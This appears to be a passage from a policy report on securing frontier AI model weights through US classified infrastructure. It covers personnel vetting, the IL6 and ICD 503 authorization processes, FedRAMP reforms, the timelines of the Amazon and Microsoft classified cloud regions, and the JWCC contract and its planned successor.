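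The government also keeps checking people after it clears them. About 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled in this continuous vetting, according to ClearanceJobs. The checks depend on follow-up, but the backlog of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 cases in a single quarter, and contractors say that some people with unresolved cases are still working in trusted positions. Cleared insiders have also leaked secrets.

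A company can start private vetting immediately and include foreign nationals. It can also base the vetting on what each person could steal, as the draft SL5 standard does, and scrutinize someone who can copy the weights much more closely than someone who can only query the model. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances, but leave open whether it is strong enough for SL5.

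One reason to doubt this is that a company that has spent months recruiting a star researcher is not a neutral judge of whether to trust him. Another is that US law generally bars employers from selecting staff by citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it, so a developer can't simply copy the government's citizenship rule.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. Information sharing looks like the most practical option for a research team. If officials could check names against their own records and warn the company about serious risks, the company could keep its foreign researchers and still benefit from some of what the government knows. Such a check would be less thorough than a clearance, and agencies might not want to share this information with a private employer.

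The tighter software interfaces that RAND suggested would also reduce the number of people who need the strictest vetting. A developer with 500 people to vet could then seek clearances for a few dozen and vet the rest privately. But a researcher without access to the weights could still steal training methods or sabotage the model.

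## Approvals: how a classified system is authorized to run

Even if the staff are cleared and the data hall is accredited, no one can load secret data onto the computers until an "authorizing official" accepts the risk of running the system. An AI developer needs this approval to serve a model to officials on a classified network, but not to store its own weights in its own data center.

### From risk category to running system

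A cloud company that wants to add a service to its Secret region so that Pentagon staff can run an AI model there goes through a six-step process.

1. **Categorize.** The Pentagon office that will use the service rates the harm if someone disclosed its information, altered it or made it unavailable.
2. **Select controls.** A control is a single safeguard, such as limiting who can log in or recording what users do. Officials start from SP 800-53, a catalog of controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
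3. **Implement.** The company puts the controls in place and describes them in a security plan.
4. **Assess.** An independent assessor tests the controls and reports any failures. The company lists the weaknesses it hasn't fixed yet and says when it will.
5. **Authorize.** The official reads the evidence and accepts or refuses the remaining risk.
6. **Monitor.** The company reports vulnerability scans every month, fixes weaknesses by set deadlines and undergoes a new assessment every year.

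The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, sets the requirements for IL6. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) requires IL6 services to meet the controls for the most sensitive unclassified systems, plus controls for national security systems and an "overlay", a package of further controls for classified information. The provider must also keep the entire service on infrastructure separate from its other clouds.

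IL6 is meant for data whose disclosure or tampering would do serious damage, but it sets no fixed level for availability. A customer that can't tolerate outages has to negotiate availability in the contract. According to a vendor's guide, Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), DISA published a newer edition in December 2025, so some details may have changed since January 2025.

### Who signs

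Usually one official approves the cloud service and another approves a particular agency's use of it.

| System | Who approves the service | Who approves its use |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified, civilian agencies | A sponsoring agency, followed by a FedRAMP review | An official at each agency that uses it |
| Secret, Pentagon (IL6) | DISA's authorizing official | An official in the part of the Pentagon that uses it |
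| Top Secret intelligence | An intelligence agency's authorizing official, or the intelligence community's chief information officer for some shared services | An official at the intelligence agency that uses it |

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, covers unclassified cloud services across the government. It doesn't approve classified systems, but its High level is the starting point for IL6.

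DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) sets out the Pentagon's procedure for authorizing cloud services. A Pentagon component must sponsor the service and provide at least two analysts for the review. These analysts and DISA's staff check the test plan before the independent assessor starts work. After the assessment, they review the results while the company fixes problems and repeats tests. A Pentagon working group comments on DISA's recommendation, and then DISA's authorizing official decides whether to approve the service. For IL6, DCSA also helps validate the assessment.

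DISA warns that analysts with little experience of the authorization process will prolong it. A government that wants faster approval could assign more experienced people to the review, if it has them.

DISA's signature gives the service a provisional authorization, which covers the risks of the service itself. The customer's official must then accept the risk to the customer's data and mission before the customer can use the service for them. In the meantime, DISA can issue a temporary authority to test so the company and its customer can begin setting up.

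Cloud providers new to Secret work face a circular requirement. Pentagon rules generally require a provider to have a provisional authorization before it wins a cloud contract. But a company can't get one at IL6 without a facility clearance, which requires a classified contract. Companies that already have a classified contract don't face this problem. For others, the Pentagon's chief information officer can waive the requirement for prior authorization, or the provider can build a private cloud on a government site and get the authorization before the cloud enters use. An AI developer would probably find it easier to work through a cloud company that already has authorized regions.

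The rules for Top Secret intelligence are in ICD 503. The current version, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, was signed in October 2024. The authorizing official must be a government employee and is normally the agency's chief information officer. A separate security assessor examines the system, and the official can approve it, approve it with conditions or refuse.

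The official must approve each system separately at each classification level, so a model service approved for Secret data needs another approval before it can run at Top Secret. Authorizing officials may delegate this power only for systems where a breach would have a low or moderate impact. A system that holds frontier weights would probably count as high impact, so a senior official would have to sign the approval. The directive sets no deadline for the decision.

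### Inheritance

A company that adds a service to an authorized region doesn't have to prove again that the site has guards or that the network is cut off from the internet. Officials have already approved those controls, and the new service "inherits" them. An agency that builds an application on the service also inherits the service's controls. First approvals are slow partly because there are no approved controls to inherit.

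Agencies often reuse approvals. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) counted 300 services with FedRAMP authorization in April 2023. The 24 largest agencies had 1,478 authorizations to use them, or about five per service.

How many security controls a customer inherits depends on what it rents. If it rents only computing power, it has to secure its own operating systems, applications and data. If it rents a finished application, it inherits most of the controls and mainly has to manage its accounts and follow its own security policies. An AI developer that installs its own software on rented machines would therefore have to show that more controls are in place than an agency that uses a model the cloud company already offers.

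An authorized region may also lack the service a customer wants. Microsoft's Secret regions offered more than 35 services when the company announced their approval in March 2020, while its unclassified government cloud had 101 services at FedRAMP High. A software company that runs its product on an authorized cloud still needs an assessment and a provisional authorization for the product itself.

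An approval also does not carry over in full to a new building. If a provider installs a private copy of an approved cloud on a government site, DISA reassesses parts of it because the equipment and location are different. An approved design should therefore speed up the authorization of a new AI hall, but the hall would still need its own authorization.

Customers inherit weaknesses as well as safeguards. If a cloud loses its authorization, a service built on it may lose its own.

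Inheritance helps most with running a finished model for government users. The software around the model can stay much the same, although a new version of the model may still need a review. Training is harder to authorize because an official authorizes a particular system in a particular environment, and researchers constantly change their code and tools. The official could authorize a cluster with rules about which changes researchers may make on their own, but someone would have to negotiate those rules. Serving a model to the public needs no government authorization unless agencies also use the service.

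### How long approval takes

The shortest official approval times are for FedRAMP, which covers only unclassified services. GSA, which runs the program, said authorizations took more than a year on average in mid-2024 and about five weeks by August 2025 (GSA, 2025).

Those five weeks probably cover only the last stage. In July 2025, FedRAMP (2025) said its reviews of agency authorizations typically took under five weeks. These reviews start after the company has prepared its system, an assessor has tested it and an agency has approved it. The earlier average may include more of this work, in which case the real improvement was smaller. By December, FedRAMP (2025) was processing these authorizations faster than its 30-day target, according to a letter from its director.

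The number of authorizations is better evidence that the program sped up. By July 2025, FedRAMP had completed 114 authorizations in fiscal year 2025, more than double the total for all of fiscal year 2024. Some of the increase may have come from clearing a backlog, and officials had caused part of the earlier delay. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that the administration had closed one route to authorization before it had a replacement.

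Much of the delay happens before FedRAMP's review. GAO sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 cloud providers, and agencies complained that providers' documents were incomplete. Providers said they had trouble finding a sponsor and had to update their infrastructure to meet the requirements. Both groups reported slow replies from others in the process. Eight providers estimated their costs at between $300,000 and $3.7 million. A frontier AI developer could easily pay that, so cost is unlikely to delay it at this level.

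DISA's account of its process lists every step toward a provisional authorization but not how long each takes. The dates for one service give a rough idea of how long a follow-on approval takes. Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models received approval at FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5 in September 2024, then at Level 6 in early February 2025 (Phillips 2025, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*).

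The gap was about five months, in a region that had been authorized for years. It doesn't measure the review itself, because Microsoft may have started the IL6 work before September or waited before submitting it. But it is a better guide than FedRAMP's five weeks to how long it takes to add a model service to a classified region.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (Department of War, 2025). It replaces the Risk Management Framework, the process the Pentagon uses to authorize systems. The new process has five phases, from design to operation, and relies more on automated checks and continuous monitoring. Its ten principles include inheritance and reciprocity. Reciprocity means accepting another organization's assessment instead of repeating it.

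The Department of War said the old framework relied too much on checklists and manual work and had slowed the delivery of secure systems. Its announcement gives no approval times for either process, so it shows what officials wanted to fix but not whether approvals are now faster.

Intelligence agencies have similar instructions under the 2024 version of ICD 503, which says they should accept one another's assessments as far as practical, without further tests. They must also accept authorizations that Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) grant for their own systems holding intelligence from the United States. But an official who thinks another US agency's assessment is inadequate can order more tests. The 2008 version of the directive was also meant to encourage reciprocity, which suggests that writing it into policy doesn't guarantee that agencies practice it.

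FedRAMP has made the most measurable changes. Its new route, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the written description of a company's security with indicators of whether the controls work, and uses automation to check those indicators. Companies in the first pilot didn't need an agency sponsor, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. This removes one obstacle that providers had described to GAO.

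The new route opened to mid-level services, now called Class C, on August 31, 2026. About nine weeks later, Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full certification in that class (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). Nearly 100 other products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic. Nine weeks is fast, though Perplexity had probably begun preparing before the route opened. The reform itself arrived slowly, as FedRAMP took more than 17 months after announcing 20x to issue the first certification in even the entry-level class.

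None of this had reached classified systems by early November 2026. IL6 builds on FedRAMP's old High level, now Class D, and no service had a Class D certification through 20x. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027. Even then, a company seeking IL6 would need the extra controls for classified systems, the facility clearance and DISA's decision.

The government can also review selected services first. In late 2025 FedRAMP prioritized three AI services and planned to act as the independent assessor itself, while its staff helped agencies review the evidence. This priority review was for the lowest of the old levels, but DISA or an intelligence agency could do something similar for a model it urgently needed.

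### What an authorization does not establish

An authorization doesn't show that a system can resist a particular attacker. A system is called high-impact because of the damage a breach would do, while RAND's security levels are defined by the attackers a system should stop. Officials consider threats and assessors test the controls, so an authorization is some evidence of good security, but it can't be translated into SL4 or SL5. DISA says it offers no warranty that following its configuration guidance will make a system completely secure.

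The official also has reasons to accept some risk. When the first ICD 503 came out, Nextgov's *ODNI* (2008) reported that managers should accept weaker security if it gave the country better intelligence. The directive's main goal was to protect an agency's ability to do its job, "not just to protect its information assets". Under the current version, officials still weigh security against the mission, the budget and the schedule. They can accept a high or critical remaining risk in a system where a breach would do severe damage, as long as they notify the intelligence community's chief information officer.

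Letting an official accept some security risk makes sense for an intelligence agency, because a perfectly protected system that nobody can use is worthless to it. This is less reassuring to an AI developer, because the agency gets the benefit of using the model while the developer bears much of the loss if someone steals the weights. An official could therefore reasonably accept a risk that the developer would refuse.

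Authorizations also become outdated. The Pentagon criticized its old process for producing a "snapshot in time", and monthly scans only partly solve the problem because they mostly find known weaknesses. A developer considering a classified region should therefore ask for the assessor's report and the list of unfixed weaknesses, if the provider is allowed to share them. The developer would learn much more from these about the risk to its weights than from the authorization alone.

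## How long the Amazon and Microsoft regions took

A company that opens a classified region works on its building, staff and approvals at the same time, so adding up the separate waits would overstate the lead time. The regions that Amazon and Microsoft have already opened are a better guide to how long the whole job takes. But companies use the word "launch" loosely, and it can refer to more than one of these events:

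1. The government signs a contract, or the company decides to build.
2. The company announces the region.
3. The company switches the region on.
4. An official authorizes the region to hold classified data.
5. The intended users can get access.

Amazon's first region has by far the best-documented start, because the contract for it ended up in court.

### The CIA's contract with Amazon

In 2011 the leaders of the US intelligence agencies argued over whether to build a cloud themselves or buy one. They had enough money to build one, but a former official quoted in Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014) said they bought one mainly to get it sooner and to keep up with commercial technology.

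The CIA ran the purchase for all 17 intelligence agencies under the name Commercial Cloud Services, or C2S. It asked for bids on June 15, 2012, after a long market survey and a draft request. The winner would install and operate a copy of its public cloud on government premises, according to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013). Five companies bid. Microsoft and AT&T protested the entry requirements, and the CIA rewrote them that summer.

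Amazon won the contract, worth up to $600 million, on February 14, 2013. The CIA had put Amazon's price at $148 million and IBM's at $94 million for the same sample of work, but thought Amazon's technology was worth the difference.

IBM protested 12 days later to GAO, which rules on contract disputes. The protest automatically suspended the work until the CIA overrode the suspension on March 15. In June, GAO upheld two of IBM's complaints, that the CIA had compared prices unfairly and that it had relaxed a software requirement for Amazon alone. The CIA then prepared to take new bids, and Amazon sued. The judge ruled for Amazon on October 7, mainly because he thought IBM had no chance of winning anyway. *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2013) sets out the reasoning and the dates.

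The dispute delayed the work by somewhere between two weeks (the formal suspension alone) and eight months (all the time between the award and the ruling). The contract gave Amazon 270 days to start a first service, so the deadline was November 2013 if counted from the award, or early July 2014 if counted from the ruling.

The cloud was online by August 4, 2014, according to an anonymous source quoted by Defense One (Sverdlik, 2014, *CIA's Amazon Private Cloud Now Online*). If work began only after the ruling, as Nextgov reported, Amazon took about ten months and was a month late. But the CIA had allowed work to go ahead in March 2013, so Amazon may have started earlier.

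Amazon also didn't have to find a site. *Spy Agency Adding Capabilities to its AWS Cloud* (AIwire, 2015) paraphrases the CIA's chief information officer, Doug Wolfe, as saying the agency had provided "nothing more than concrete pads and power". Securing power could be a large part of an AI developer's work, so ten months would be optimistic for a new AI hall on an empty site.

The agencies couldn't make full use of the cloud as soon as it was switched on. In June 2014 the CIA was still testing Amazon's security against its own standards, which Wolfe called an "interesting sort of clash of cultures". He expected a robust service to take months longer than the first one, according to FedTech's *The CIA Prepares to Launch Cloud Services* (2014). He declared the cloud fully operational in February 2015, but said the CIA was using it less than he had hoped.

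Some of the delay came from largely nontechnical work. In an interview with Gourley, *CTOvision interviews CIA CIO Doug Wolfe on Commercial Cloud Services*, Wolfe said early achievements included working out how agencies would operate in the cloud and writing policies for it.

*Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (Darrow, 2015) reported that a contractor's engineer was having trouble with autoscaling, which adds and removes machines as demand changes. The engineer expected fixes within six months. The CIA had marked down IBM's bid over the same feature.

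Amazon's later accounts date the launch of this first Top Secret region to 2014 but don't give a separate date for its authorization.

### Amazon's later regions

Amazon opened its Secret Region on November 20, 2017. AWS said in a later update that DISA had granted the region a provisional authorization at IL6 by then. But when AWS announced the launch, it said the assessment under ICD 503, the intelligence agencies' rule, was still to come. A region can therefore open with one approval while it waits for another.

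Intelligence agencies could buy the new service through C2S immediately, but everyone else needed their own contract, which could take years. In April 2021, more than three years after the launch, Amazon said that users of a Secret network at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific could now reach the region, as could the center's outside customers in the Navy and the Pentagon (ExecutiveGov, 2021). Other military users may have had access sooner.

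Defense contractors waited even longer to run classified systems of their own there. Amazon opened its Secret cloud to them on June 30, 2026, after a multi-year effort with DISA and DCSA, according to MeriTalk. Northrop Grumman was the first customer and put its first workload in the original region, now called Secret-East (Washington Technology). The delay was probably due to the agencies having to settle how rules written for contractors' own computer rooms would apply in a shared cloud. Construction didn't cause it, because the region had been running for more than eight years when Amazon opened it to contractors.

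An AI developer with a facility clearance and classified work could now rent Secret-level computing there instead of building its own.

Amazon's two newest classified regions took much less time, at least when measured from their public announcements. The second Top Secret region, Top Secret-West, already had its accreditation when AWS announced it in 2021. Amazon said on June 10, 2025, that it would open a second Secret region that year (The Washington Times, 2025). Secret-West was available by October 22, with services authorized under both ICD 503 and IL6 (AWS, 2025).

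Amazon had probably done most of the work on Secret-West before it announced the region, because building several data centers and getting them approved takes longer than four months. It didn't say when it decided to build the region or when construction started.

### Microsoft, Google and Oracle

Microsoft announced Azure Government Secret in October 2017, about a month before Amazon's Secret Region opened. Microsoft received IL6 and ICD 503 approvals for it in March 2020, nearly two and a half years after the announcement. The IL6 authorization replaced a temporary one, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DISA Grants IL6 Provisional Authorization to Palantir Federal Cloud Service*, so some customers may have started using the service earlier.

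Microsoft announced its Top Secret cloud on December 7, 2020 (Route Fifty, *Microsoft introduces Top Secret cloud*, 2020). At the time, the company had recently finished building the regions and was working with the government on accreditation (Microsoft, *The broadest range of cloud innovation across US government data classifications*). The cloud became generally available in August 2021 (Redmondmag, *Microsoft 'Azure Government Top Secret' Goes GA*). According to Microsoft, it had more than 60 services by then, an authorization under ICD 503 and buildings accredited to ICD 705.

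Those eight months are the best public evidence of how long a company may wait after its data centers are finished, but they are only a rough measure. Microsoft may have begun the approval process during construction, as the rules for SCIFs require, and it may have spent some of that time adding services.

Microsoft's Top Secret cloud opened seven years after Amazon's. For most of that time Microsoft had no large intelligence contract to build for, because C2S had a single supplier, so the gap doesn't show how long the cloud took to build. The CIA opened the work to more suppliers in 2020 with C2E, a follow-on contract under which Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM compete for individual orders (Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to 'phenomenal partnership'*).

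Google and Oracle came to this market later than Amazon. Both won places on C2E and joined JWCC, the Pentagon's cloud contract, in 2022. A place on C2E lets a company compete for orders but doesn't authorize its cloud to hold classified data, so we can't infer from the contract dates how long either company took to get a classified service approved.

### The public intervals

The table gives the main intervals between public dates, rounded to the nearest month.

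| Region | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's first Top Secret region | Request for bids, June 2012 | Contract, February 2013 | 8 |
| | Contract, February 2013 | Switch-on, August 2014 | 18 |
| | Court ruling, October 2013 | Switch-on, August 2014 | 10 |
| | Switch-on, August 2014 | Full operation, February 2015 | 7 |
| Amazon's first Secret region | Opening with IL6, November 2017 | Access for the Navy center's users, April 2021 | 41 |
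| | Opening with IL6, November 2017 | Opening to contractors' own systems, June 2026 | 103 |
| Amazon's second Top Secret region | Announcement, 2021 | Opening with accreditation, 2021 | 0 |
| Amazon's second Secret region | Announcement, June 2025 | Opening with authorized services, October 2025 | 4 |
| Microsoft's Secret regions | Announcement, October 2017 | IL6 and ICD 503 approval, March 2020 | 29 |
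| Microsoft's Top Secret regions | Announcement, December 2020 | General availability, August 2021 | 8 |

The intervals that start with an announcement are lower bounds on the lead time, and some are nearly useless as estimates of it. A company chooses when to announce a region and has good reasons to wait until the buildings are up and approval looks likely, since a missed date would embarrass both it and its customer. The interval of zero in the table is the extreme case. Even the 29 months for Microsoft's Secret regions exclude any work the company did before October 2017.

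C2S is the exception because the bid protests made its early dates public. It took 32 months to go from the request for bids to full operation, not counting the 2011 debate and the market survey.

The intervals that end with access for a new group of users include time when the users were in no hurry, or when nobody had tried to connect them. The 103 months before contractors could run their own systems in the Secret Region are therefore very weak evidence of how fast the government could have let them in if it had considered this urgent.

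The table also has only six cases, all from two very large companies that succeeded. A company that gave up on a classified region would have had little reason to publicize it. The record therefore supports a rough claim that Amazon needed between 10 and 18 months to get a first service running once it had a signed contract, a powered site and a cloud design that already worked commercially. There is no public example of a faster start from bare ground.

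### Services and chips arrive late

A new region doesn't offer every service the company sells to the public, because each one, such as a database or a tool for managing encryption keys, needs its own approval.

Amazon's Secret Region had been open for more than two years when DISA authorized another 15 of its services at IL6, bringing the total to 26. Evaluators from the intelligence community had checked that the services met 859 security controls (AWS). AWS reported that another ten services followed in a later round. By 2026, AWS's *DoD CC SRG*, its list of Pentagon-authorized services, had 79 entries at IL6 and 170 at the lowest impact level in Amazon's ordinary US regions.

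The Secret Region therefore has a little under half of the services on the ordinary list. The gap with the commercial cloud is probably wider, since the list leaves out any commercial service that the Pentagon hasn't authorized at all. The growth since 2020 is also a little smaller than it looks, because Amazon used to count its main database service once and now lists each version separately.

Microsoft started with a similar gap and narrowed it quickly. Its Secret regions had 73 services by August 2021, about twice as many as when it announced their approval in March 2020. Its Top Secret regions opened with more than 60 services, so Microsoft seems to have reused much of what it learned from the Secret regions.

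Wolfe gave a more favorable account of C2S in 2015, when he said that Amazon's new features reached the intelligence agencies "shortly thereafter". That may have been true of improvements to services the agencies already had, but it doesn't match the later record for new services at the Secret level.

Whether the missing services matter depends on the task. To run a finished model for officials, a developer mainly needs computing power, storage, networking and key management, and Amazon's Secret Region has had all of these since at least 2020. It now also has Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. AgentCore, a related service for AI agents, is authorized for sensitive unclassified data but not yet for Secret data, so an agency that wants agents may have to build more of the software itself.

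New chips also reach classified clouds late. Amazon began renting out servers with Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, in July 2023. It added those servers to its Secret cloud on August 15, 2024 (AWS (2024)), almost 13 months later.

The next generation, Blackwell, was in Amazon's Virginia region by July 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in US East (N. Virginia)* (2025). It took until May 2026 to reach even the unclassified GovCloud. AWS (2026) listed Blackwell servers in three commercial regions and GovCloud, but in no classified region. Amazon could have installed some in its classified regions without advertising it. If it hadn't, the lag at the Secret level was already at least nine months. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI computing for the government, which may shorten future delays.

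A lag of about a year is tolerable when running a finished model for officials, because older chips can do this if there are enough of them, though more slowly and at a higher cost per answer. The lag would be a serious handicap for training, because a developer inside the classified region would be using last year's chips while its competitors outside used the newest ones.

### What a new region can skip

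Several of the hardest parts of C2S were one-time work that projects today can build on. Intelligence leaders had to decide whether to trust a commercial company with Top Secret data, and Amazon had to make a public cloud work without the internet. The CIA's security staff had to learn how such a cloud protects data, and its managers had to write the first policies for using one.

Amazon could also use the existing C2S contract to offer its Secret Region to intelligence agencies in 2017, so the agencies didn't need another competition. If a similar contract had been in place before C2S, the 16 months between the request for bids and the court ruling would have been unnecessary.

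The physical work doesn't get much shorter with each new region, which still needs land, power, accredited buildings, cleared staff and its own authorization. Customers also still have to move their systems to the cloud. At an Amazon conference, the NSA's chief information officer said his agency was three or four years into moving its capabilities to Amazon's cloud and was still bringing new data centers online (Nextgov).

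A new region may also have to meet a stricter security standard than the existing ones did. The Pentagon's list of authorized clouds, Cyber Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers 2025* (2025), has Amazon's Secret Region at IL6 "moderate", while DISA's rules from the same year start from the stricter High set of controls. Amazon could have met the older standard first and upgraded while the region was running, but a new region would presumably have to meet the High standard from the start.

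An agency that wants to run a finished model for its own staff can build on nearly all the work that Amazon and the CIA did after 2013, using an existing type of contract, an existing region and services that officials have already approved. A developer that wants to train its own unclassified model in the same region would be a new kind of customer, and someone would have to decide who sponsors it, who pays and whose rules apply. Contractors who already had clearances and classified work spent years settling similar questions with the government before they could use Amazon's Secret cloud.

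## The JWCC contract: buying classified cloud from four companies

The Pentagon took more than five years to get a department-wide cloud contract. The Department of Defense's work statement for JWCC traces the effort to September 2017, when the deputy secretary of defense ordered a faster move to the cloud. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on JWCC in December 2022. Only some buyers can order through the contract. They now avoid nearly all of that wait, but they can order only what the four companies offer.

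### How JEDI failed

The Pentagon's first attempt was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years for a single company. Officials wanted one supplier partly because they thought holding a competition for every order would be slow. But a contract with one winner gave the losers a strong reason to sue.

Oracle challenged the plan before the award and lost. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019, and Amazon sued, alleging errors in the evaluation and improper pressure from President Trump. A judge stopped the work in February 2020. In July 2021, with the case unresolved, the Pentagon canceled JEDI and said the contract no longer met its needs. Amazon's lawsuit probably contributed to the decision, since officials had warned Congress that a long court fight would put JEDI's future in question.

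The Pentagon then invited several companies to bid for a replacement and picked all four big American cloud providers (Demarest, 2022, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*).

The JWCC award came about 37 months after the JEDI award. The delay was probably shorter for classified work, because Microsoft couldn't have provided classified services immediately. JWCC was awarded 33 months after Microsoft's Secret regions were approved and 16 months after its Top Secret cloud opened. Microsoft might have opened them sooner if the court hadn't stopped JEDI. But Pentagon offices could still buy cloud services through separate contracts in the meantime.

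### What the four companies had to offer

The four companies share a $9 billion ceiling under JWCC, according to Amazon's signed copy of the contract, *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), from Washington Headquarters Services (WHS), the Pentagon office that ran the purchase. The signed copy gives the contract three years and two one-year options, so it ends by December 7, 2027, although MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace* calls it a ten-year contract.

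The Pentagon guaranteed each company only $100,000 in orders. JWCC is mostly a price list with agreed terms, and the Pentagon pays for what it uses.

The contract has separate order lines for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret services, and each level had its own deadline. The deadlines below run from the award on December 7, 2022.

| Level | Deadline for offering services | Date | Data centers required by then |
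|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | At award | December 7, 2022 | 2 |
| Secret | 60 days | February 5, 2023 | 2 |
| Top Secret | 180 days | June 5, 2023 | 2 |

Within 18 months of the award, each company needed three data centers at every level, at least two of them 400 miles apart and on separate power grids.

By each deadline, a company also had to submit all the documents officials needed for a provisional authorization. The Pentagon could use the services only after granting that authorization, and the deadlines didn't include the time officials took to review the documents.

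A company that started building after the award could hardly have met the Top Secret deadline, since even Amazon's first service for the CIA took at least ten months. A company that started when the Pentagon asked for bids, in November 2021, would have had a more realistic period of about 18 months, but it would have had to spend the money before knowing whether it had won.

Companies needed a facility clearance to win a place, but not a working classified region. A company without a classified region could sell unclassified services immediately and add Secret and Top Secret services to its JWCC catalog once officials had authorized them. The most immediate penalty for being late was therefore lost orders. It is unclear whether Google and Oracle, which entered the classified market later than the other two, met their deadlines.

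The work statement also required "commercial parity" within 18 months, meaning that each company had to offer its full commercial range at every classification level, on hardware of the same generation, unless the Pentagon granted an exception. Judging by its public lists, Amazon was still well short of this in 2026, in both services and chips, though it may have received exceptions. Either way, an AI developer shouldn't assume that a parity clause will put the newest chips in a classified region.

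### From request to running service

Orders under JWCC are called task orders. The Navy's cloud office, for example, placed orders with all four companies in June 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*. Suppose a Pentagon office wants to use an AI model that a cloud company already offers in its Secret region. The contract documents and the authorization rules imply roughly these steps:

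1. The office describes what it needs and estimates the cost with the companies' online price calculators.
2. A contracting officer gives the four companies a chance to compete for the order. The officer can skip this in some cases, such as when the need is too urgent.
3. The contracting officer signs the order and sets a spending limit.
4. The cloud company creates the accounts, checks that the services match the order and lets the users in.
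5. The office's authorizing official accepts the risk of using the service with the office's data. This work can start earlier.

The JWCC work statement requires a virtual machine to start in under ten seconds, excluding operating system boot time. The competition and the customer's authorization probably take much longer, but there is little public evidence about how long a whole order takes. By August 2024, DISA, which now manages JWCC, was looking for a faster way to contract (Albon, 2024, *DISA eyes more vendors, faster contracts for joint cloud successor*), which suggests that ordering was slower than it wanted.

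The Pentagon's hopes for JEDI had some merit, since a single supplier would have made the second step unnecessary. But even a slow task order should be much faster than a new contract. JWCC took almost 13 months from the request for bids to the award, and the CIA's contract with Amazon took eight months, or 16 including the dispute. A standing contract therefore saves at least most of a year, and more if a losing bidder would have sued.

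JWCC doesn't cover services to move existing systems into the cloud. An office that needs outside help to bring in a model and its software may have to buy that help separately.

### Why a standing contract doesn't guarantee chips

A task order buys capacity that a company already has. If the Secret region has no idle AI chips, the company has to install more, and possibly extend the building and get the extension approved.

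JWCC gives the companies little reason to install spare chips in advance. The Pentagon can stop using a service at any time without a penalty. It also doesn't accept "reserved instances", which are longer-term commitments to a set amount of computing, although it may consider them for individual orders. These terms make sense for a department that doesn't want to pay for idle machines, but they are poorly suited to an emergency plan that depends on them.

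The Pentagon should at least know how much computing capacity is available. Each company has to report every month how many processor cores are in use and how many are free, including those in graphics processors, the chips that most AI models run on. Officials could check these reports before promising anyone capacity for a frontier model.

The value of orders so far also suggests that JWCC hasn't paid for much new AI capacity. By September 2026 the Pentagon had committed about $1 billion through the contract, according to GovTribe data reported in Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). Amazon had received $564 million and Microsoft $291 million, which leaves roughly $175 million for Google and Oracle.

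These figures are compatible with the $9 billion in most headlines, which is the most the department may spend. They don't separate classified from unclassified orders, and public data may omit some secret spending. They also count only money committed so far, so the full potential value of the orders could be higher. Still, $1 billion over almost four years for all cloud services is less than a single large AI hall can cost.

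### The Unified Cloud Marketplace

DISA's planned successor to the JWCC contract was called JWCC Next until a May 2026 draft renamed it the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace. The draft divides the marketplace into three tiers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing* (2026). The first is for the largest cloud companies, the second for a wider range of cloud services, and the third for small businesses and newer technology companies.

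The contract for the first tier, UCM Core, has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. It is open to US-based "hyperscale" providers, meaning companies with very large global clouds. Bids were due on October 6, 2026, and DISA expected to begin awarding contracts in 2027.

The replacement is already late. DISA had planned to launch it in early 2026, according to MeriTalk. DISA first asked companies for information in November 2024 (GovernmentContracts.us, *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)*, 2026) but didn't issue the final request for bids until 22 months later. JWCC can run until December 2027, which gives DISA some time, but another long legal dispute could use it up.

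Smaller AI cloud providers will have to wait longer. *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that DISA wants to expand beyond the four current companies. In May 2026, DISA asked industry for input on the lower two tiers (SamSearch, *JWCC UCM Industry Query on XaaS*, 2026), which will have a separate contract, UCM Premier. This contract will cover computing from companies that aren't hyperscale, which could include firms that mainly rent out AI chips. Washington Technology reports that DISA expects to issue the final request in early 2027 and make awards in the third quarter.

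A small provider with a place on UCM Premier would still need a clearance, an accredited building and an authorization before it could host classified data, so it is unlikely to add much classified capacity before 2028.

The May draft also calls for AI services, including model training, at every classification level. JWCC's work statement already required the companies to let users train models at every level, but it described the kind of service without specifying how many chips the companies had to provide.

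### Whether an AI company needs a sponsor

An AI company can't use JWCC to buy protection for its own weights, because only Pentagon contracting officers can place orders. Users must belong to the department or be partners in its missions. A developer would therefore need a government office as its sponsor, and the sponsor's duties depend on the task.

Sponsorship is easiest when officials want to use a finished model, because the sponsor is then just a customer. The developer can offer the model through a cloud company's JWCC marketplace if the model can run on that company's own infrastructure and has at least a provisional authorization.

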